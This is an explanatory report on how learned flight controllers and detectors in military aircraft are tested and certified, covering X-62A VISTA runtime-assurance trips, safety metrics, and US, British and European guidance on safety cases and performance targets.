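A recogniser that looks excellent on a balanced test set could easily be one of those weapons. A realistic exercise with few targets and many tractors would expose its false alarms, but someone has to insist on holding that exercise. The same auditors turned to military AI projects specifically in October 2026.

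## Counting safety violations in flight: the X-62A test aircraft

Software that flies an aircraft can't be tested mostly on stored pictures, as a target recogniser can, because each command changes the inputs that come next. A simulator can supply those inputs, but they are accurate only if its designers modelled the air, the engine and the opponent correctly. Since December 2022 the US Air Force has let learned agents, programs that turn the aircraft's situation into flight commands, fly a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA, in simulated combat. The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Conventional safety systems can take control from the agent, so testers can count how often an agent breaks a safety limit and how often it has to be stopped.

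### How an agent flies the aircraft

The best-known flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its contractors trained agents in simulators by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for success). *Autonomy for the World*, by the contractor Shield AI, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day against ever stronger opponents. Agents trained this way learn only what the reward and the simulator include. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added structural limits before live flight.

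*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a simulated X-62A. The learned controller set the throttle, roll rate and load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity, or g). On the real aircraft, conventional software converts such commands into movements of the control surfaces.

The X-62A also has an older safety system. The Air Current reports that it checks more than 200 limits, that engineers proved it in the late 1990s, and that the US Air Force Test Pilot School did not change it when upgrading the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that for a moment after a trip, things still look as if they are going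 wrong. The safety pilot can also disconnect the agent at any time.

The people running a test can also stop the fight. Shield AI gives two of the "knock-it-off" criteria, which required the aircraft to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. Before live flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90 percent of its attacking fights and lose fewer than 10 percent of its defensive ones.

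### Runtime assurance, step by step

The safety trips are an example of runtime assurance, in which a separate, conventionally built monitor takes over when a learned component approaches a safety limit. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, explain the attraction: verifying an autonomous controller by traditional means might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A monitor has a much smaller job. In its usual form it works like this:

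1. Predict where the aircraft would go if it began a fixed recovery manoeuvre now.
2. Compare the worst point on that path, such as the lowest altitude, with the limit.
3. If the margin has almost gone, replace the agent's command with the recovery manoeuvre.
4. Hand control back once the agent's commands are safe again.

The prediction follows the recovery manoeuvre because nobody can predict what the agent will do. As long as the recovery would still work, the agent's next action doesn't matter.

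Suppose the limit is a floor at 10,000 feet and the recovery is a hard pull-up. With *v* for the speed of descent, *t* for the delay before the aircraft responds and *a* for its upward acceleration after that:

height needed = v·t + v² / (2a)

In a dive at 300 feet per second, with a delay of one second and an acceleration of 64 feet per second squared (about 2 g), the aircraft needs about 1,000 feet to stop descending, so the monitor has to act at 11,000 feet to keep it above a floor of 10,000. At 600 feet per second, the aircraft needs about 3,400 feet. An alarm fixed at 11,000 feet would therefore be far too late for the faster dive, and one fixed at 13,400 feet would interrupt the slower dive unnecessarily. If the real aircraft takes half a second longer to respond than the monitor's model predicts, the faster dive ends 300 feet below the floor.

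Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that switch to a planned manoeuvre from filters, which change the agent's command only as much as necessary. After taking over, a latched monitor keeps control until a stated condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues class the X-62A's trips as switching, although the trips hand control to a person and not back to the agent.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler design on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends two commands:

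command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* is the smallest margin that the recovery would leave, and β sets how sharply the monitor takes over. If β were 0.002 per foot, the recovery command would make up 2 percent of the blend at a margin of 2,000 feet, 37 percent at 500 feet and all of it at zero. The recovery was a level turn through 180 degrees. A proof shows that the blend never takes the aircraft past the limit, provided the aircraft behaves like the model and the recovery works from where it starts. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

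In these tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test points, the system kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and turned it away from a boundary while the pilot was steering towards it. The system also intervened well before the aircraft reached the floor, and made it bob up and down when the pilot kept pushing.

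Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent, although the load factor went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. The overshoots look harmless, but they would be violations under a strict count, so whoever counts violations has to set the tolerance before the flight.

### What to count

An agent, a monitor and a safety pilot in one aircraft yield at least five measures.

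| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per engagement | Breaches of the flight rules / engagements flown | An active monitor can keep it at zero for a bad agent |
| Trips per flight hour | Interventions by the monitor / hours under the agent's control | An agent that avoids the fight scores well |
| Margin at closest approach | Smallest separation − required separation | It ignores how fast the aircraft were closing |
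| Needless interventions | Interventions without which no limit would have been broken / all interventions | Someone has to replay the event in a simulator, which may be wrong |
| Pilots' trust | Takeovers that were unnecessary, and necessary ones that never came | Counting the second kind needs an event in which the pilot should have acted |

A report has to give violations and trips together. Suppose two agents each fly 100 engagements over 20 hours and neither breaks a rule. Agent A sets off two trips, both needless. Agent B sets off 40, and replays show that 30 of them prevented a breach. Both agents have a violation rate of zero, although trips prevented a breach by B 1.5 times an hour.

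The number of rescues also helps to estimate a rate for the risk matrix. If the monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, B would break a limit 1.5 × 0.001 times an hour, or about once in 670 hours. This assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the agent's. A stuck altitude sensor could make both fail at once, so the true rate would be higher.

Trust is the hardest of the five to measure. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights in two-seat L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physiological responses, for clues to whether they trusted the agent while they attended to other work. A pilot's calm is a good sign only if the agent is trustworthy. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024) reports that after an hour in the X-62A in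 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said he would trust the agent to decide whether to launch weapons. He added that humans would always have oversight when weapons are used. An hour of mock combat without weapons is weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with launch decisions.

### The flights and the published results

| Date | Test | Published counts | Published safety result |
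|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | First flights, against simulated opponents | 12 flights, more than 17 hours | No major issues, some differences from simulation |
| December 2022 to September 2023 | Air Combat Evolution, up to dogfights with a piloted F-16 | 21 flights, over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes | No breach of the training rules, and no use of the safety switch in the dogfights |
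| Announced February 2026 | HAVE REMY, missile evasion | Over 100 test points | No figures |
| April 2026 | HAVE HEAT, interception with a live infrared sensor | 8 flights, 27 interceptions | No figures |
| April 2026 | HAVE HOLIDAYS, limits set by an operator | None | No figures |

The first row combines the flight count from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) with the hours in I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*. The second row comes mostly from an Air Force release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Its 21 flights may include some of the earlier 12. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began. The difference is small, but it changes the denominator of every rate.

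DARPA does not detail the "differences" from simulation, but Shield AI gives one example. On early flights the agent closed on its target too aggressively for a gun shot, and the pilots suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built that rule into the training, and the company reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety. The fault was discovered because experienced people were in the aircraft. A count of violations could have missed it, since an agent can close alarmingly fast without breaking the 1,000-foot rule.

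The figures for closest approach have a similar weakness. Kohler says the aircraft in the 2023 dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is 1,000 feet outside Shield AI's 1,000-foot limit. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, two aircraft flying straight at each other would cover that extra 1,000 feet in 0.57 seconds. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the two aircraft on Kendall's flight raced "within 1,000 feet of each other". Taken literally, that would have broken the separation rule. The figure is more likely to be a reporter's round number, but this could be checked only against the flight log.

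### The aircraft's record and the agent's

There is good evidence that the monitored aircraft is safe to test in. Gray told The Air Current that all these flight tests had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, explains that the X-62A can carry very immature software that may perform poorly, without really endangering the aircraft or crew.

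A safe flight is therefore weak evidence about the agent. If the arrangement protects the crew from a poor agent, a flight with a poor agent will also end safely.

Two of the published results are evidence about the agents. Valpiani, quoted by The Debrief, reported "no violations of the training rules" with the learned agents, and Kohler reports that no test pilot had to use the safety switch in the dogfights. The trips mainly protect the aircraft's own flight envelope, so they probably cannot explain why the aircraft stayed apart. The agents' flying must have contributed, and so did the pilot of the other F-16, who had strong reason to avoid a collision.

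The official accounts do not give the number of engagements or the number of trips, so nobody outside the programme can calculate the first two measures in the table. Who won the dogfights is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agent that kept to the rules was fighting hard or holding back.

The agents also kept changing. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines a flight, and an official told AFRL that the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a violation, the result would be consistent with a violation rate as high as about one flight in eight. Rapid revision is a sensible way to develop software, but it means that the clean record covers a series of agents, and the last version may have flown only once or twice.

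### Missile evasion and limits set by an operator

In HAVE REMY, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on an agent that dodges missiles. The company's announcement, quoted in The Aviationist, describes training on billions of simulated missions and software updates within hours. The project also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation.

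The mismatch between the agent's behaviour in flight and in simulation would be a useful sixth measure, because an increase can warn of trouble before the aircraft nears any limit. But a perfect match shows only that the agent flies as it did in the simulator. If the simulated missile turned too slowly, the agent will repeat a manoeuvre that gets a real aircraft shot down. The company calls the transfer from simulation "robust" but does not quantify it.

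HAVE HEAT partly addressed a criticism made in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that the X-62A's tests lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 an agent steered the aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 interceptions over eight flights. The opponent was still friendly: according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, the target was a T-38, an American trainer jet.

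HAVE HOLIDAYS, flown in parallel, dealt more directly with safety limits. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a test of "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its operators have set. The test also put an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft. If rules like these work for any agent, a unit could change suppliers and keep its monitor.

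Limits that an operator can change are harder to verify than the 200 fixed ones, because the operator may set limits that no recovery can satisfy. The formula for a level turn, which Singletary and colleagues use for their recovery manoeuvre, shows how. With *V* for speed, *g* for gravity and φ for the angle of bank:

turning radius = V² / (g·tan φ)

At 600 feet per second and 60 degrees of bank, the aircraft's turn radius is about 6,500 feet, so it needs a width of nearly two and a half miles to reverse direction. At twice the speed and the same bank, it needs nearly ten miles. If the operator draws a corridor two miles wide, the aircraft cannot turn round at either speed without leaving it. A safe system would have to reject such a corridor before take-off, and a thorough test would include some that it should reject. Kohler does not say which limits the school tried, or whether the aircraft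 exceeded any.

### Where a monitor has nothing to act on

A monitor needs a quantity that it can measure, such as altitude or load factor, and a limit to compare it with. It cannot apply the rule "do not intercept an airliner" in this way, because an altitude monitor cannot check what the infrared sensor is following. A second recogniser could check this, but it would normally be a learned component too.

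A safety monitor also needs a safe fallback. Level flight is nearly always safe over an empty test range, but with a missile approaching, a steady level turn may be the worst thing an aircraft can do. A monitor that commands such a turn to protect the airframe could get the aircraft destroyed. A missile launch cannot be undone, so any check on firing has to come before it.

Limits can also conflict. Avoiding a collision might take a 6 g turn when the load limit is 4 g, or a dive when the aircraft is just above its minimum altitude. Someone has to decide in advance which limit the monitor will let the aircraft break. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that has not yet broken any limit, because it is still at the minimum allowed distance from its leader, but is closing too fast for any monitor to prevent a collision.

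The X-62A avoids much of this by carrying a safety pilot and restricting its tests. Hobbs and colleagues, planning a formation flight with an agent, limited it to daylight and clear weather, had the lead aircraft fly a planned manoeuvre and gave the safety pilot control if other traffic came near. The Air Force wants more than 1,000 drones that will have no pilot on board. A safety trip on one of them would have to hand control to another program or to a remote operator over a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

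### The airworthiness advisory on "complex functions"

Before an aircraft flies, U.S. Air Force airworthiness officials check it against the criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. On 26 October 2022, about five weeks before the X-62A's first AI flights, the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness issued a two-page advisory on learned software, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022). Jacqueline Janning-Lask signed it as the service's Technical Airworthiness Authority.

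A "complex function" is software that relies on learning or adaptive algorithms, such as neural networks, instead of pre-programmed behaviours. The advisory states that such software typically does not meet all the handbook's expectations for software verification. A programme that uses it for a safety-critical function may therefore need a special architecture and a tailored version of the criteria, and should consult the airworthiness experts early.

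The advisory doesn't mention runtime assurance or specify any architecture, but the X-62A provides an example of a possible one. Officials can assess the trips, which are ordinary software with a long record, and let the agent change from one day to the next. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), also advises that design choices can make a learned component less critical.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a monitor with time to act moves an agent from control category 1 to category 2. Where a mishap could kill, however, the criticality index stays at 1, so the developers must still do the code analysis. Tailored airworthiness criteria could let a programme focus its effort on the monitor, provided that the officials who approve the tailoring ask how often the agent triggers it.

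The advisory sets no pass mark and is not binding on its own. Dayton Aerospace, a consultancy, still listed it as current in its *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* in early 2026. The company's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* reports that in May 2026 a new edition of the handbook replaced the one the advisory cites. The advisory's wording covers every edition, so the change need not affect it.

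The new edition separates the checks that a programme must finish before flight testing from those it can leave until operational use. That would suit a learned agent on a crewed test aircraft, because officials could check the monitor first and collect evidence about the agent in the air. A drone has no safety pilot to take over from the agent during those flights, so its automatic fallback would have to be good enough before the first one.

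## Performance targets and safety cases in British military aviation

Before a British military aircraft enters service, its programme must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is more specific about the evidence a learned component needs than the US Air Force's advisory on complex functions, which leaves this open. The British regulator's five-page notice covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features, and AI in military air traffic equipment. It replaced the regulator's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), which had a narrower scope.

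The notice is guidance. It is still listed in the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), last updated in August 2026, but the notices listed there are not regulatory requirements. In May the Military Aviation Authority (2026) announced plans for more guidance on AI and autonomy, which it also expects to be advisory.

### What the safety case should contain

Suppose a surveillance drone uses a learned detector to spot other aircraft in camera images, so that the drone can turn away in time. The regulator wants a performance target for the context in which the detector will operate, such as no more than one missed aircraft in 1,000 flying hours by day, outside cloud and below 10,000 feet.

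The team then has to demonstrate the target with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Even if the detector never misses, raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about one and a half times as many flying hours. The notice has no scale linking the severity of a failure to a percentage, so each programme has to propose one and persuade the regulator to accept it.

Flight-test hours count as evidence only for the model that was tested. This is a good reason for the regulator's advice that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, unlike the X-62A's agents. The regulator considers that a safety-related system that keeps adapting in service would be significantly challenging to certify.

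The regulator also recommends conventionally built safety monitors, like those on the X-62A, to limit what the whole system can do. The safety case should include the risks from the learned component and the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of them. For the detector, the entry should give the rate, the confidence level and the assumption that future flights will resemble the test flights.

The Military Aviation Authority holds that nobody can test a learned component, or complex conventional software, in all foreseeable conditions, and that testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Development assurance is the controlled work of setting requirements, designing to them and checking each step. The programme should therefore expect the component to behave oddly at times, and design the aircraft to tolerate this.

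That position is sound, but development assurance normally relies on tracing each requirement down to the code, which is often impossible for a learned component. The regulator concedes that it cannot yet prescribe a solution that doesn't rely on safeguards elsewhere in the design. The monitor therefore has to make up for weaknesses in both the testing and the development process.

### The directive behind the notice, and who signs

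The sentence on targets and confidence comes almost word for word from the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, where it is compulsory. The directive also requires teams to keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the operational design domain, and to monitor performance in use. According to the directive, the difficulty of assurance will present too much risk in some applications, and the armed forces must not adopt AI in those cases.

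A team that cannot comply with these rules may tailor them if it assesses and manages the added risk. In its covering note, the Ministry calls much of the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development.

Approval under JSP 936 depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
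| Critical or Severe | The Ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A Defence-wide body, such as the committees for requirements and investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The armed service or other large organisation concerned, which may delegate |

The rating uses the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A programme that claims to have a good monitor can therefore set an easier target for its detector and get approval from someone more junior.

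The aviation regulator reviews the AI separately. For an aircraft that needs certification, the applicant should submit a Military Certification Review Item for the regulator's agreement. This document sets out how the applicant intends to assure the AI. For smaller drones that do not need certification, scrutiny depends on the risk to life, and the regulator advises programmes to contact it early.

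Seventeen defence organisations also each have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers set up governance and report on it every year, but they do not test or certify systems. Project owners manage most risks locally and escalate the larger ones.

Flying requires separate permission. A Release To Service authorises an aircraft type for service flying within stated limits, and aviation duty holders, the commanders personally answerable for risk to life, decide whether to operate it. Several kinds of Military Permit To Fly cover trials and special cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *Request for suggestions to improve the Military Permit To Fly Regulatory requirements* (2026) invited comments on these permits. The regulator is also reviewing its rules on safety cases, the Release To Service and duty holders in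 the 2026–27 financial year.

### Globally at least equivalent

If a learned component replaces a person or an older system, JSP 936 requires the team to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may argue that the component is "globally at least equivalent" (GALE), meaning that it performs no worse overall than what it replaces. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned the route.

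A target based on human performance can be set only if someone has measured that performance. Suppose a drone replaces a patrol aircraft whose crew kept a lookout. Nobody knows how many aircraft the crew failed to see, because an aircraft that passes unseen at a safe distance leaves no record. The number can't be worked out from a clean accident record, which also reflects air traffic control, other pilots' eyesight and luck. The British underwater-vehicle researchers had the same problem measuring the performance of human divers.

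The programme would have to run a trial, flying known aircraft past both the crew and the detector. Even if each missed 20 of 1,000 encounters, at 95 percent confidence the detector's true miss rate could still be about one percentage point higher than the crew's, or roughly 50 percent higher in relative terms. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 4,200 encounters for each. Crews who know they are in a trial may also look harder than they do in the sixth hour of a patrol.

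A detector can also be "globally" equivalent to the crew and still perform worse in some conditions. Suppose the crew misses 2 percent of aircraft in any weather, while the detector misses 0.5 percent in clear air and 9 percent in haze. If a tenth of encounters are in haze, the detector misses 1.35 percent overall, fewer than the crew. In a region where half the encounters are in haze, it misses 4.75 percent, more than twice as many as the crew. An equivalence claim therefore needs a stated operating context just as much as an absolute target does.

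A drone with the same accident rate per flight hour as the old aircraft will have ten times as many accidents if it flies ten times as many hours.

### From an aircraft hazard to a component target

The alternative is to start from the hazard and work down. Suppose the drone may get onto an uncorrected collision course no more than once in a million flying hours. Besides the detector, it has a conventional monitor that picks up the transponder signals of other aircraft and orders a climb. The monitor fails once in every 1,000 times the drone needs it. The hazard arises only when both fail:

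hazard rate = detector's failure rate × chance that the monitor fails when needed

For the overall failure rate to be one in a million hours, the detector may fail about once in 1,000 hours if the monitor is in place. If ten aircraft an hour come close enough to matter, that allows one miss in 10,000 aircraft. Without the monitor, the limit would be one miss in ten million aircraft.

The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. Many gliders carry no transponder, and a glider is also thin, pale and hard for a camera to pick out. If β is the share of the detector's misses that have a cause which also defeats the monitor, then:

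hazard rate = detector's failure rate × [β + (1 − β) × 0.001]

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Hazard rate if the detector fails once in 1,000 hours | Detector failure rate needed to meet the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 hours | 1 in 2,000 hours |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 hours | 1 in 11,000 hours |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 hours | 1 in 101,000 hours |
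| All | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

If only one miss in a hundred involves a glider of this kind, the hazard is 11 times as frequent as the safety case allows. Making the monitor better at everything else would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the gliders.

Establishing independence through ordinary flying would take too many hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the detector's misses, the programme would need about 3,000 misses with the monitor working every time. At one miss per 1,000 hours, that is three million hours, as many as it would take to demonstrate the limit for the whole aircraft directly. The evidence for independence has to come from design features, such as separate sensors, power supplies and software, and from tests that deliberately try to make both the detector and the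 monitor fail, which should include flying gliders past the drone.

### A proposal from civil aviation

Civil aircraft engineers already set quantitative safety objectives, which are upper limits on the average probability of a harmful event. They divide these objectives among pieces of hardware but assign software only a level of rigour, much as MIL-STD-882E does. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require numerical objectives for learned components as well, and works out how such an objective could be applied down to the level of a single image. The British notice calls for a target but gives no method for deriving one, a gap that Pai's proposal fills.

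Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are the main safeguard, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. When this limit is divided among the system's parts, allowing for two signs per flight, the learned detector may fail to confirm a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations.

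The detector gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms the sign if at least six contain a detection. It therefore fails when the detector misses seven or more. With *m* for the chance of missing the sign in one image, and C(12, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12:

chance of failure = the sum for *k* from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

This reaches the limit of two in 10,000 when *m* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about five in 100,000 and leaves a margin. A detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet a limit 500 times lower than its own miss rate. An earlier study of the same system used a rougher formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections. By Pai's formula, that miss rate gives about four failures in 10,000, twice the limit.

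The weak point is again the assumption of independence, because 12 images taken seconds apart show the same sign in the same light. Suppose low sun affects one sign in a hundred, and the detector misses those signs in 80 percent of images and other signs in 9.3 percent. The average is still 10 percent, so the detector meets the requirement for single images. But in low sun it almost always fails to confirm the sign, so it fails on about one sign in a hundred overall, about 49 times the limit.

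Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but replies that the formula serves only to set requirements, which testers must check on real sequences without assuming independence. This is a fair defence if they check the limit for whole encounters as well as the error rate per image, since that would expose the low-sun fault. Checking the encounter limit would require extensive testing, however. Pai's calculation of about 26,400 independent test samples is for the error rate per image. Confirming the limit of two in 10,000 directly would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure.

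The method does not yet cover false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. European rules are also still changing. The British notice refers programmes to the second issue of guidance from EASA, Europe's civil aviation regulator, but EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue and formal rules on trustworthy AI.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The team still has to turn its target and test results into an argument that a regulator can examine. The guidance that the notice suggests includes AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages using the example of a driverless car that has to recognise stop signs. At each stage, the team fills in a template, which is a diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each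 one is supported by a piece of evidence. The diagram also records the assumptions and context in which a claim holds.

| Stage | What the team measures | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | How often a careful driver misses a stop sign | How many missed signs are acceptable |
| 2. Requirements | Whether simulated cars are safe when the component just meets its requirements | Whether a chosen score captures what safety needs |
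| 3. Data | The number of images for each condition, and labelling errors in a sample | Whether images from elsewhere are similar enough |
| 4. Training | The scores of candidate models on internal test data | How to trade missed signs against false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Scores on data the developers never saw | Which hard cases are realistic |
| 6. Deployment | The same scores on the car's own computer, then performance in use | Which changes should reopen the safety case |

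In the first stage, the team turns the hazard of driving through a stop sign into requirements for the component. It has to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the last requirement allows nearly 18 false detections a minute. That rate is safe only if the rest of the car requires several detections before braking, as Pai's system does.

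The second stage replaces these three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and this step is the most likely to go wrong. A detector that finds 91 of 100 signs and raises no false alarms scores 0.91 and passes, although it misses 9 percent of signs and the safety requirement allows only 5 percent. Paterson and colleagues do require the team to show that the threshold satisfies the original requirements, and a careful reviewer would find the mismatch. Testing the three original figures would be simpler.

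The detector also has to reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction. The ranges in the example produce 1,728 combinations. Demonstrating 95 percent detection in every combination, at 95 percent confidence, would take at least 59 independent images per combination with no misses, or about 102,000 images in all. Some combinations cannot occur, but experts have to decide which.

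For the third stage, the example uses German photographs taken with a different camera. The team removes road signs that Britain does not use, argues that the cameras are comparable, and adds synthetic images because too few of the photographs show heavy rain. Each step is reasonable, but only the count of rainy images is a measurement. Labelling also involves judgement. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81 percent of the time.

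In the fourth stage, the developers train many models and choose among those that pass. They record the reasons for their decisions, such as starting from a network built for a driverless truck because they believe the scenes are similar.

The fifth stage provides the strongest evidence, because a separate team tests the chosen model on data the team has collected "using an adversarial mindset". These data contain more hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk, than real driving does. They expose faults well, but the team has to weight the results by the operational profile before comparing them with a limit per hour.

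The last stage is to check that the model still works after engineers have compressed it to fit the car's computer, and then to monitor it in service. Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody had thought of. In a trial of a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, users found that the tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue. A count of right and wrong diagnoses would not have included this error, and the team had to revise its hazard analysis.

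Teams have used AMLAS on a wildfire alarm, a system that recommends sepsis treatment and an automatic braking system for cars. These trials show that people can complete the process, but not that the resulting systems are safer. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise safety metrics as an open question. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (Hawkins helped develop AMLAS) find that it lacks a detailed method for setting safety requirements or judging whether they are good enough. A programme could therefore complete all six stages and still base its safety case on the wrong performance target.

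### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

People writing a safety case start with the claim that their system is safe and then look for evidence to support it. Safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose warning about probabilistic methods Green repeats, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had treated the work as paperwork and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. The government created the Military Aviation Authority in response.

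The AMLAS templates do not remove the problem, because they have places for claims, context, assumptions, justifications and supporting evidence, but none for a reason to doubt a claim. One box is for a justification that the internal test results show the model meeting its requirements. Choosing among many models adds to the problem. If 20 inadequate models each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing the internal test, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would pass.

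Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers who don't write one have the same bias, and their assumptions are harder to find. Once a team has written down its assumption that its German photographs are good enough for British roads, a reviewer can dispute it. Independent verifiers are also assigned to find faults, and the regulator has to agree to the approach. Some safety engineers add "defeaters" to the argument, or reasons why a claim might be false, and the team has to answer each one.

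The reply is convincing only if the critics have enough time, access to the data and no stake in the delivery date. The Nimrod also had a written safety case, and its reviewers did not stop it. Fixing the target and the test in advance, and using the verification data only once, would protect a programme better.

The British notice also calls for monitoring in service for "counter-evidence of system Safety", and a programme can decide in advance what would count. If the true rate at which the drone's detector misses aircraft is no more than one per 1,000 hours, the chance of four or more misses in its first 1,000 hours is at most 2 percent. The safety case could state that a fourth miss grounds the drone until somebody has explained it. The programme would need another way of detecting misses, such as comparing the detector's log with radar records, because the log will not include aircraft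 that the detector missed.

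## The European Defence Agency's catalogue of trustworthiness properties

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries develop and buy equipment together, has published a catalogue of 47 trustworthiness properties. A ministry could choose from these, whereas a British programme has to work out for itself which performance targets belong in its safety case. The catalogue also gives a way to measure some of the properties, such as repeatability. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, so European buyers have no binding civilian list to use instead.

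### Who wrote it, and its place in a purchase

The catalogue grew out of a workshop in September 2023, which drew more than 200 participants and 50 proposals from companies and universities. A volunteer working group then wrote the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) and its six annexes. Twelve of the 42 members listed in the paper came from Airbus, Thales or Leonardo, all large arms suppliers, and four came from defence ministries (two from Italy's and one each from Spain's and Romania's). The group set no pass mark. The suppliers know the technology, but they would also have to meet any pass mark the group set.

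The EU's defence ministries approved the paper, which the agency offers as "food for thought" and which commits nobody to anything. It proposes that a purchase should go roughly like this:

1. The ministry writes the properties it needs into the technical specification.
2. Before the critical design review, at which the buyer examines the detailed design, the team lists the risks and links each one to properties.
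3. The designers add a safeguard against each risk.
4. Testers use the properties' metrics to find out whether the safeguards work.
5. The people responsible decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

One annex gives sample risks and another lists the properties. The remaining four cover software tools, use cases, human factors and standards. Step 4 depends on the properties having usable metrics, but many of them have none.

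### What the 47 entries contain

Each entry in the agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) has a definition, a line for references and a line for metrics. The table sorts the entries by what the metrics line contains.

| What the entry offers | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A formula or another quantity that testers can calculate | 11 | Availability, repeatability, accuracy |
| A graded judgement | 4 | Explainability, transparency |
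| A description, plus techniques or a pointer to other work | 17 | Robustness, testability, reliability |
| A description only, with "None" under metrics | 15 | Predictability, autonomy |

A few entries could move up or down a row, but about two-thirds would still give testers no defined calculation or grade.

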